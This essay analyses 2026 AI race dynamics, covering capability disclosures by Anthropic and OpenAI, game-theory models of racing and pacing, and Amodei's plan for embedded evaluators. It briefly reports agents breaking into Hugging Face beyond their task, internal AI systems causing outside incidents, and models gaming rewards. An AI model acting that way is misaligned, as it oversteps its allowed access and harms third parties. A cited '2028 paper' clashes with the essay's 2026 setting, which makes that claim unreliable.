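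Anthropic's public risk report in August also shows what readers miss without an outsider. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but "about two" would have given readers a much better idea of the speedup.

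The rounding mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, and concluded from the public one that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

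### Kaplan's reply

By publishing its figures, OpenAI put pressure on Anthropic to do the same. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, suspected that METR's unredacted report already contained equivalent scores for Anthropic's models, and argued that such numbers couldn't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI had released its own. thezvi expected Anthropic to wait anyway until 14 December, when the post-listing restrictions on its public statements would end.

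On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with other labs on measurement. If Calvin was right about the METR report, Anthropic published information it had redacted less than a month earlier as too useful to competitors.

Kaplan also raised three objections to perplexity as a measure for pacing: it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already conceded most of the first objection. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, and perplexity stayed flat for a long stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even as the models improved.

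Gaming would be a particular problem if labs agreed on a limit, because a lab close to it would want a worse score. It could easily get one by choosing a less predictable test text or leaving similar material out of its training data. A limit on pretraining would also give labs a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can still improve a model after pretraining. That would be unfortunate, because staff at both companies worry about reinforcement learning teaching models to game their rewards.

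All three objections are stronger against using perplexity to limit development than against publishing the figures. An incomplete measure can still show that something has changed, particularly when a lab reports it for a series of its own models.

### When disclosure calms a rival

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built their model of technology races to study this kind of choice. Each developer starts with some level of capability and decides how much to spend on safety. More safety means worse performance in the race, and the better performer is more likely to win. Less safety raises the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. They compare three situations:

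- capabilities are unknown, so that developers don't know even their own;
- capabilities are private, so that each developer knows only its own;
- capabilities are public, so that everyone knows everyone's.

When developers' progress becomes public, those that discover they are far apart relax, because cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins. But if they discover they are close, they have more reason to cut corners, because a little extra speed could decide the race.

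A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows when each effect is larger. Two labs compete for a prize of 100. Each lab that cuts corners adds ten percentage points to the risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. In a lopsided race, the stronger lab wins whether or not either lab cuts corners. In a close race, each lab has an even chance if both or neither cut corners. If only one does, it wins 80% of the time.

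If both labs know the race is lopsided, neither gains by cutting corners, so both stay careful. If both know it is close, a lab facing a careful rival gets 0.9 × 80 = 72 by cutting corners and 50 by being careful. If the rival cuts corners, the lab gets 0.8 × 50 = 40 by doing the same and 0.9 × 20 = 18 by being careful. Cutting corners is better for each lab whatever its rival does, so both do it, and the risk of disaster is 20%.

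Now suppose neither lab knows whether the race is close or which of them is stronger. A lab that cuts corners gains 22 if the race is close and loses 5 on average if it isn't, so cutting corners is worth it whenever the chance of a close race is above about 19%.

| Chance that the race is close | Average risk of disaster if neither lab knows | Average risk if both know |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 2% |
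| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 20% | 18% |

Disclosure does harm when labs would otherwise have complacently assumed they were far apart. It helps when they would otherwise have cut corners for fear of a close race, and it helps most if that fear is often mistaken. News that they are close would hardly have surprised OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell competing products and whose models had reached nearly the same level in hacking within weeks of each other in the spring. That makes OpenAI's release less dangerous than the theory might suggest, but it also means the release probably calmed nobody.

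Microsoft, by contrast, could compare its score directly and see that it was well behind OpenAI's latest models. In the example, a lab relaxes when it learns that it is well behind. Microsoft responded by supporting more openness and coordination. This is consistent with the model, though a company with access to OpenAI's test data is not a typical rival.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace fits the model less neatly. In the model, developers' capabilities are fixed, so only the present gap matters. But if two labs are level today and one is improving twice as fast, the slower one might decide it must act before a gap opens. A report that the pace of progress has doubled could alarm rivals more than a score would, especially if it omits evidence that might help them judge how long the faster pace will last.

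If a lab close to a decisive lead is far ahead of its rivals, the model seems to favour publishing capability figures, because followers who learn they can't win have no reason to take risks. This assumes that followers will accept defeat. A government that expects the winner to gain permanent power over it may turn to sabotage or spend far more on its own programme, and the model includes neither response. Disclosure is more likely to calm another company, whose losses would be commercial, than a hostile state. Publishing is dangerous even among companies if the lead is only a few months and one more advance might decide the race.

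The leader also needs information about its followers, since otherwise it can't tell whether it has time to be careful. OpenAI learned nothing about its rivals from its release until Microsoft and then Anthropic answered. A one-sided disclosure informs the labs behind without giving the leader any grounds to slow down. A leader therefore gains more from exchanging figures than from only publishing its own, though labs that use different test texts will first need a way to compare their scores.

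### Methods, safety and capabilities

Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness helps explain why the two companies' choices were more alike than the reaction suggested. OpenAI revealed the level of its capabilities and Anthropic revealed how fast its own were improving, but neither revealed its methods.

A lab close to a decisive lead has more reason to withhold its methods than any other information. Once a follower knows them, the leader can't take them back, and it loses the months it might have used for safety work. Anthropic's redactions are therefore easy to defend if it uses the time for safety work, but the public evidence casts some doubt on that. METR found Anthropic's progress doubling during the same weeks in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to thezvi, Anthropic said in the filing for its listing that this call did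 not describe its own plans for developing or releasing models.

Safety findings are the easiest to share in principle, but the METR case shows that Bostrom's categories can overlap. Governments need to know whether anything will slow AI research at Anthropic, because that is a safety question, but a rival could use the same answer to decide where to invest. A lab close to a decisive lead would face this problem constantly, because the best evidence that its systems were about to become dangerous would often also show how it had got so far ahead.

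Confidential review partly solves this problem, since it lets people who can judge the evidence see it without giving it to competitors. thezvi goes further and wants Congress to see METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Much depends on the reviewers' terms. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and the safety group Apollo Research. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

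Publishing capability figures would harm a leading lab less than publishing its methods, but more than publishing safety findings, because the figures could prompt a government to take control. A lab therefore has the strongest selfish reason to stop publishing them just when its lead is about to become decisive. OpenAI's post does not commit it to publishing its next model's score.

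## When rivals restrain themselves: models of short and long races

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said such an agreement is very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines why coordination is so hard.

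Other researchers have modelled the same problem and reached very different conclusions. Much of the disagreement is about how long the race lasts. Rivals have something to lose by cheating when they expect to face each other again, but may not when the race is about to end.

### A race with a finish line

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built one of the simplest models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how careful to be. The model has four main variables:

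- *n* is the number of teams;
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*;
- *s* is the level of precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete);
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, where *c* is its skill and *s* is its level of precaution, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, so *e* measures how much it minds a rival winning. If *μ*, the maximum possible skill, is large, skill affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

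Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by some gap. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by at least that gap. It would then succeed with probability *s* − gap. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

*s* = gap ÷ *e*,

so this is the most care the leader can take without tempting the second team to gamble. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader is only 30% safe. If enmity is half as strong, the same gap lets it be 60% safe, and once the gap is as large as *e*, it takes every precaution. This is Bostrom's argument about slack in mathematical form, and it supports withholding.

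The formulas also give the overall risk of disaster. These figures are for *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five increases the danger in every case in this table. Outside the table's range, Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

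Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, and warn that secrecy can hinder the trust this requires. So a leader that hides its work gains a longer lead but may face more hostile rivals, and the model doesn't show which effect is larger.

The surprising result is that a race is safest when teams don't know each other's capabilities, or even their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later qualified this with an information model in which teams can take fewer risks once they learn that one of them is far ahead.

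Each team in this model makes a single choice, and then the race ends. No team can slow down on condition that the others do, or speed up again if they cheat. That may be a fair picture of the last weeks before a team gains a decisive strategic advantage, but not of a contest that has already gone on for years.

### What repetition changes

The usual way to add time is to repeat the prisoner's dilemma. For two labs, cooperating might mean keeping to an agreed pace. Game theorists name the four payoffs as follows:

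- *T*, the temptation, goes to a side that defects while the other cooperates;
- *R*, the reward, goes to each side if both cooperate;
- *P*, the punishment, goes to each side if both defect;
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, goes to a side that cooperates while the other defects.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player's highest payoff comes from defecting while the other cooperates (*T*), followed by mutual cooperation (*R*), mutual defection (*P*), and cooperating while the other defects (*S*). Axelrod (1981) used the repeated version in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* to study when selfish players would cooperate without a central authority. American and Chinese labs are in roughly the same position as those players.

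The harshest way to enforce cooperation is the grim strategy, which the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes. A player cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects for ever. Let *δ* be the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. If both labs use the grim strategy, a lab that keeps cooperating gets

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R* ÷ (1 − *δ*).

A lab that defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth

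*T* + *δP* ÷ (1 − *δ*).

Cooperating is at least as good if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Labs that value the next round at least half as much as this one can keep cooperating. The threshold is also 0.5 for the arms race in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, where weapons cost 1 to build and a country that arms alone takes 2 from the other.

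The game may also end after each round, with probability *q*, because one lab has reached a decisive lead. The next round is then worth only *δ*(1 − *q*). With *δ* = 0.9, cooperation requires 0.9 × (1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5, so *q* can be at most about 0.44. Two labs could therefore keep cooperating even if each round had a 40% chance of being the last.

That calculation keeps the temptation *T* at 5, but one successful defection near a decisive lead might win far more. If *T* rises to 20, the threshold becomes 17 ÷ 19, or about 0.89, and cooperation holds only while *q* is below about 0.6%. If *T* is above 21, cooperation fails even if the game never ends. A larger temptation therefore undermines cooperation more here than a shorter race does, and a lab approaching a decisive lead would probably face both.

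The length of a round also matters, because a round represents the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. Suppose labs value next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's, and each year there is an even chance that the race ends. With the original payoffs, cooperation holds only if the labs can catch a cheat within about ten months. Faster detection allows cooperation to continue closer to the end of the race.

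A known end date is much worse for cooperation than an uncertain one. Suppose both labs know that round ten is the last. Nobody can punish a lab for defecting in that round, so both defect. In round nine they have no future cooperation to protect, so they defect then as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts David Hume's version, about two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help first has no selfish reason to return it. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

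Nobody knows when an AI lead would become decisive, and this uncertainty keeps cooperation from unravelling. Better measurement could remove that uncertainty. If two labs concluded from published capability scores that the next model would decide the contest, they would be in a game with a known last round, and cooperation could unravel. This is an argument for withholding capability figures late in a race, though withholding them would also make cheating harder to detect.

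### RAND's two race games

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply these ideas to the United States and China. In their first model, each country decides once whether to develop AGI at a baseline rate or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both also lose *c*, which represents dangers such as loss of control or misuse. If only one accelerates, the country that keeps to the baseline rate reaches AGI first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

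A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting the shared cost *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16. When *c* is less than 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is more than 16, each prefers to be careful if the other is, but both accelerating is also stable, because a country can't avoid the shared cost by being careful alone.

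The game with the higher cost is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either can settle for a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rational players should have no trouble cooperating in a stag hunt if one moves first and the other can see it. This is an argument for the leader to slow down openly, because if the danger is great enough, the follower then has a reason to slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, slowing down first would give the follower an advantage.

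Abraham and colleagues then repeat the game until AGI arrives, with the same probability of arrival in every round. Until then, each country also earns something from ordinary AI progress. Suppose each earns 5 a round if both are careful and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 6. If the gain is still 16 and the shared cost is 10, a single game would be a prisoner's dilemma. But when the game repeats and both countries use the grim strategy, the paper's condition for cooperation holds as long as AGI has less than about a 63% chance of arriving in any round. A country that cheats benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before the other country reacts, but it bears the shared cost whenever AGI arrives.

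If AGI is certain to arrive in the current round, the calculation is the same as in the single game, and cooperation fails. Abraham and colleagues admit that the chance of AGI would probably change over time. If that chance rises and both countries can foresee the round in which cooperation will break down, the unravelling argument also applies to the earlier rounds.

Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND. When Root's game is played once, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. The competition gets worse when Root adds decisive "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous systems.

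The two RAND papers agree that large shared risks can help rivals restrain themselves, but differ on whether repetition does. Repetition helps only if the victim of cheating can still punish the cheat. A country that has lost its data centres to sabotage, or its deterrent to a new weapon, can't do much in the next round.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh replace rounds with continuous time, so each firm can change its speed at any time. Their model is the most useful of these for studying pacing, because a firm can slow down without stopping for good.

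Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which sets how fast its capability grows. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits, and this risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. The follower's capability doesn't affect the risk, so a firm that is behind can race safely.

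Before any disaster, a firm earns profits at the rate

exp(*αA* − *βB*),

where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. The number *α* measures how much its own progress helps it, and *β* measures how much its rival's progress hurts. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two sets of strategies. Under the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing profile, what a firm does depends on its position:

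- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race on.
- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- A firm that is ahead does whatever pays best against a racing follower. It may slow down or pause while the follower catches up, race for a while first, or never slow down.

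#### Which outcome both firms would choose

Take rates per year, with *g* = 0.4 and *α* − *β* = 0.1, and suppose the risk is constant above the threshold. Two level firms that race together see their profits grow by 10% a year. If they pace, profits grow by 0.4 × 10% = 4%. Racing therefore adds six percentage points of growth, which the firms have to weigh against the risk of losing everything. For a firm that discounts the future at rate *r* and faces a hazard *λ*, the two outcomes are worth

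racing: 1 ÷ (*r* − 0.1 + *λ*)

pacing: 1 ÷ (*r* − 0.04).

Pacing is at least as good once *λ* reaches 0.06, a risk of slightly under 6% a year. The discount rate does not change this threshold because it affects both sides equally.

#### Which outcomes can last

That calculation shows what the firms would choose if they could choose together. An equilibrium instead requires that neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own. The results for constant risk fall into three regions.

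1. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
2. If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
3. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, the boundaries are 0.06 and 0.18. The lower boundary is also the point at which the firms jointly prefer pacing, because a firm that races always gets at least the value of joint racing. But between 0.06 and 0.18 the firms can still end up in a race that both would rather avoid, so knowing that pacing is better for both isn't enough to predict that it will happen.

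A leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing is safer only briefly and loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, such a leader would get 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits if it slowed down until its rival caught up, and 0.3448 if it raced at once. It therefore races for a gain of about 1.5%, although slowing down would have been worthwhile if its rival had been willing to pace.

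A leader has to be willing to give up its lead, and its willingness depends on how large the lead is. The last column of the next table applies the model's formulas to a leader exactly at the safety threshold, with a discount rate of 0.2 and the lead measured in years of full-speed development.

| Yearly hazard | Equilibria | Largest lead the leader will give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Racing | None |
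| 0.08 | Racing and pacing | 0.6 years |
| 0.12 | Racing and pacing | 2.2 years |
| 0.16 | Racing and pacing | 4.9 years |
| 0.20 | Pacing | Any |

At a hazard of 0.12, a leader two years ahead lets its follower catch up and then keeps pace with it. A leader three years ahead keeps racing, even though doing so carries a risk of about 11% a year. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a bigger gap makes the leader more careful, because it is about to win anyway and gains nothing by hurrying. In the present model nobody ever wins, so a leader that slows down loses profits to its competitor.

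The two models therefore disagree about how a longer lead affects safety. For a real lab, the effect depends on whether it can slow down without losing its lead. A lab that keeps its methods secret while it does extra safety work assumes that it can.

Whether firms pause also depends on how long the pause must last. With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.12, firms that are level and have gone too far will pause only if safety research can catch up within about two and a half years. If it needs longer, they race on, because throughout the pause they would earn less and still be exposed to the danger.

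Faster safety research makes pacing an equilibrium under a wider range of conditions. If *g* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the boundaries fall from 0.06 and 0.18 to 0.03 and 0.09. A leader that shares safety methods could raise *g* for everyone, provided the methods don't also improve capabilities. This gives the leader a reason to share them even if it doesn't trust the follower's goodwill.

The threat of a race can also keep firms from racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, level firms can sustain permanent pacing whenever both prefer it to racing at every stage. Each firm paces as long as the other does and races for ever after any departure, much as in the grim strategy. But cooperation can still be dangerous. If a firm's own progress raises its profits fast enough, two firms can do even better by taking turns developing above the threshold, even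 though the public shares the danger and gets none of the profits.

### What rivals can't see

So far we have assumed that each firm knows the other's exact capability. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that reveal a model only when they deploy it, after a fixed delay. A firm can then break an agreement to pace and race in secret until it deploys the first of its new models. By then it has a lead equal to (1 − *g*) times the delay. Its rival can start racing too, but can't catch up if the first firm keeps going at full speed.

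With the numbers used above, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about 13 months at a hazard of 0.08 and 3.7 years at 0.12. From 0.18 upwards, pacing can survive any delay, because the danger alone deters cheating. At exactly 0.06, where the firms are indifferent between pacing and racing, even a short delay breaks the agreement. Hidden capabilities therefore do the most harm when the known risk is moderate, which is also when a lab can most easily persuade itself that one more secret model would be harmless.

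The lengths of these delays depend on invented growth and discount rates, so they aren't evidence that labs can safely hide models for a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside the labs could shorten the delay.

In the model, hidden AI systems are harmless and unprofitable until the firm deploys them. The assumption that they are harmless is wrong, because internal AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic have already caused incidents outside the companies. If secret systems can cause a disaster before anyone sees them, a lab that cheats bears more of the risk and has less reason to cheat. But a lab can also use a secret system to speed up its research, which makes cheating more attractive. The model leaves out both effects, and it's hard to say which is larger.

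*Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the extra risk. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, Fudenberg and Koh find that both can keep racing for ever, which makes disaster certain. Each keeps going because a firm that stopped alone would lose too much before its rival noticed and stopped as well.

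Trust matters as much as visibility. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but if it is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster can both be equilibria. Faster detection can then do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still. Partly effective inspections could therefore be worse than either no inspections or very good ones.

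### What a decisive win would change

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* omits the possibility of a decisive win, and this is its most important omission. A bigger lead brings higher profits, but the leader never takes everything or makes it impossible for the follower to return to the race. Both firms have the same fixed top speed. A leader can't use its AI to speed up its research, as it could with recursive self-improvement, and a follower can't catch up more easily by building on the leader's work. Both firms also know where the safety threshold is, which no real lab does.

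A decisive win would weaken the threats that hold the firms to pacing. A follower can threaten to race forever if the leader cheats, but that won't deter a leader whose cheating would put it permanently out of reach. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to a long race, in which the follower always gets another chance, but a much weaker guide to a race that a few months of secret progress might decide.

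### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from the opposite assumption, that the first to deploy AGI takes nearly everything. Two players each decide whether to deploy. Deployment costs *I*, the prize is worth *V*, and the AI is safe with probability *π*. If it isn't safe, both players lose *D*. The follower gets a share *F* of the prize, which may be close to zero. The payoffs are

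leader: (1 − *F*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *FπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected harm from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Making the disaster worse therefore doesn't make anyone wait. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back and can retaliate expects to survive.

Suppose the AI has an even chance of being safe, *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the follower gets nothing. A player prefers leading to following if the prize exceeds 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". With a prize of 60, deploying is worth −30 and letting the other player deploy is worth −50, so both rush to deploy even though each expects to lose by it. If *D* doubles to 200, the top of the region rises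 from 120 to 220, so a worse disaster enlarges the region.

The Lowy Institute's plain-language version of the argument concludes that it is rational to ignore the risk, because everyone shares the danger of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. That conclusion is too strong, because the numbers above leave out the case in which neither player deploys, which is worth 0 to both. A player that expects its rival to wait would be choosing between 0 for waiting and −30 for deploying, and would wait.

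Tan's result therefore depends on assuming that the rival will deploy. Tan's model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default, as Tan acknowledges when comparing it with RAND's. Waiting is close to worthless under that assumption, but the assumption largely determines the conclusion. If a rival would respond to a visible pause by pausing too, waiting can be the most valuable thing a lab does. Waiting also gives everyone more time for safety research, which in Tan's formula raises the chance that the AI is safe.

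The disaster cancels out only if it is equally likely no matter who deploys. A player that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With *D* at 100, a player that puts its own chance of safety at 60% and its rival's at 50% values leading by an extra 10. In this case, a worse disaster encourages racing. Several AI companies have justified their existence in roughly this way, and two rivals can easily each believe that their own AI is the safer one.

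The premium reverses when a lab thinks its rival is more careful. The lab then has a reason to let the rival go first, as OpenAI's charter once promised to do. Safety information that a lab can check might therefore change who wants to lead, even when the size of the danger has no effect on that.

### How much second place has to be worth

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the winner's advantage, *W*, as a variable. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, so the winner takes everything at *W* = 1 and it makes no difference who wins at *W* = 0. Each side can race or accept a moratorium. Racing improves a side's odds of winning but lowers safety from 1 to 0.85.

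The paper's formula for the odds of winning also depends on the size of the lead and the amount of technological uncertainty. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. If neither side leads, each has a 50% chance of winning when both pause, and a side that races while the other pauses has about an 82% chance. A side gains by racing against a paused rival only if *W* is above about 0.39.

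With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time if both pause. Even if the winner takes everything, it has no reason to break the moratorium, because racing would raise its chance of winning only to 97%, at a 15% risk of disaster. The laggard would raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing, and is better off doing so if *W* is above about 0.22. A winner-take-all prize therefore gives the laggard a reason to break the moratorium.

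Tan reaches a similar view of the end of a race through a different argument. Reliable monitoring would let a leader with a secure lead slow down and concentrate on safety. But the same monitoring could show a laggard that its rival is about to succeed, and the laggard might then deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan therefore wants inspections to come with a guaranteed share of the prize. As an alternative, Tan considers a bond that a developer would forfeit for deploying without a safety certificate, but accepts that nobody could post it, because it would have to be twice the cost of global ruin to work fully.

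The guaranteed share would have to be large. In the example with an even chance of safety, the follower needs about 45% of the prize, or 83% of what the leader keeps, to close the suicide region. In the moratorium example, the laggard has to expect at least 78% of the winner's payoff. The inputs are invented, so the similarity between 83% and 78% may be a coincidence. But the figures suggest that a leader couldn't persuade a rival to hold back near the end of the race with token concessions, such as a few safety papers or early access to an older model.

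## The 2026 plans to slow the frontier together

In September 2026, the head of one leading lab proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that all the leading labs slow down. One reason was that AI had been improving far faster since the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacking systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

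He wants labs to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and to let outsiders confirm that they have, but he didn't ask anyone to stop training models. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he would value even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

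The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. But Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, seems to have had in mind withholding progress rather than slowing it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

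### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier lab would give a team from an outside body such as METR roughly the access its own employees have. The team would check whether the lab follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the lab trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Amodei sees it as the step that would let labs verify any later promise about pace.

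Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competition law hinders some of this coordination, so Amodei wants an antitrust waiver. Because laws take time, he urges companies to start setting standards voluntarily in the meantime, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped the superpowers' missiles.

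Until China agrees to something, the size of the democracies' lead limits the second step. In a passage quoted by Qian, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that aren't slowing down will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible with chip controls and measures against distillation and theft. Anthropic had recommended most of the same policies in its 2028 paper as a way to lock in a lead, but Amodei wants to use the lead to make time for safety.

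### How much time a lead can buy

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how large that budget is. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, and write each side's speed as a fraction of full speed. Then

months until the follower draws level = lead ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed).

If the leader runs at half speed and the follower at full speed, a seven-month lead lasts 7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 months. The leader makes seven months of progress in that time, so it gains seven extra months for safety work. If the follower slows to three-quarters speed because it has less new work to copy, the lead lasts 28 months and the leader gains 14 extra months.

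| Leader's speed | Lead lasts, follower at full speed | Extra time gained | Lead lasts, follower at three-quarters speed | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 28 months | 7 months | Indefinitely | No limit |
| Half | 14 months | 7 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| A quarter | 9 months | 7 months | 14 months | 10.5 months |
| Zero | 7 months | 7 months | 9 months | 9 months |

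If the follower continues at full speed, a leader with a seven-month lead can gain at most seven months, however much it slows down. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which would require a longer lead or a slower follower.

If the follower is slower, the leader gains more from slowing down gently than from stopping, and it keeps its lead as long as it never drops below the follower's speed.

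These figures are based on the leader using up its whole lead. A leader that wants to keep three months of it can use only four. The three-quarters speed is also an assumption, and a follower probably wouldn't slow down at once, since it would still have several months of the leader's released work to learn from.

### Whether American labs could slow down and stay ahead

ChinaTalk considers what would happen if the government restricted what American labs put into research, for instance by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate the work. It concludes that American labs would lose a sizable part of their lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a lab that gives up half its compute loses less than half its capability.

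The earlier conversion, in which each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months, gives a rough size for that chunk. Halving research compute would set the American labs back about three months, and quartering it would set them back about six and a half. If the true lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk estimates, halving would shrink it to about six months and quartering to about two and a half.

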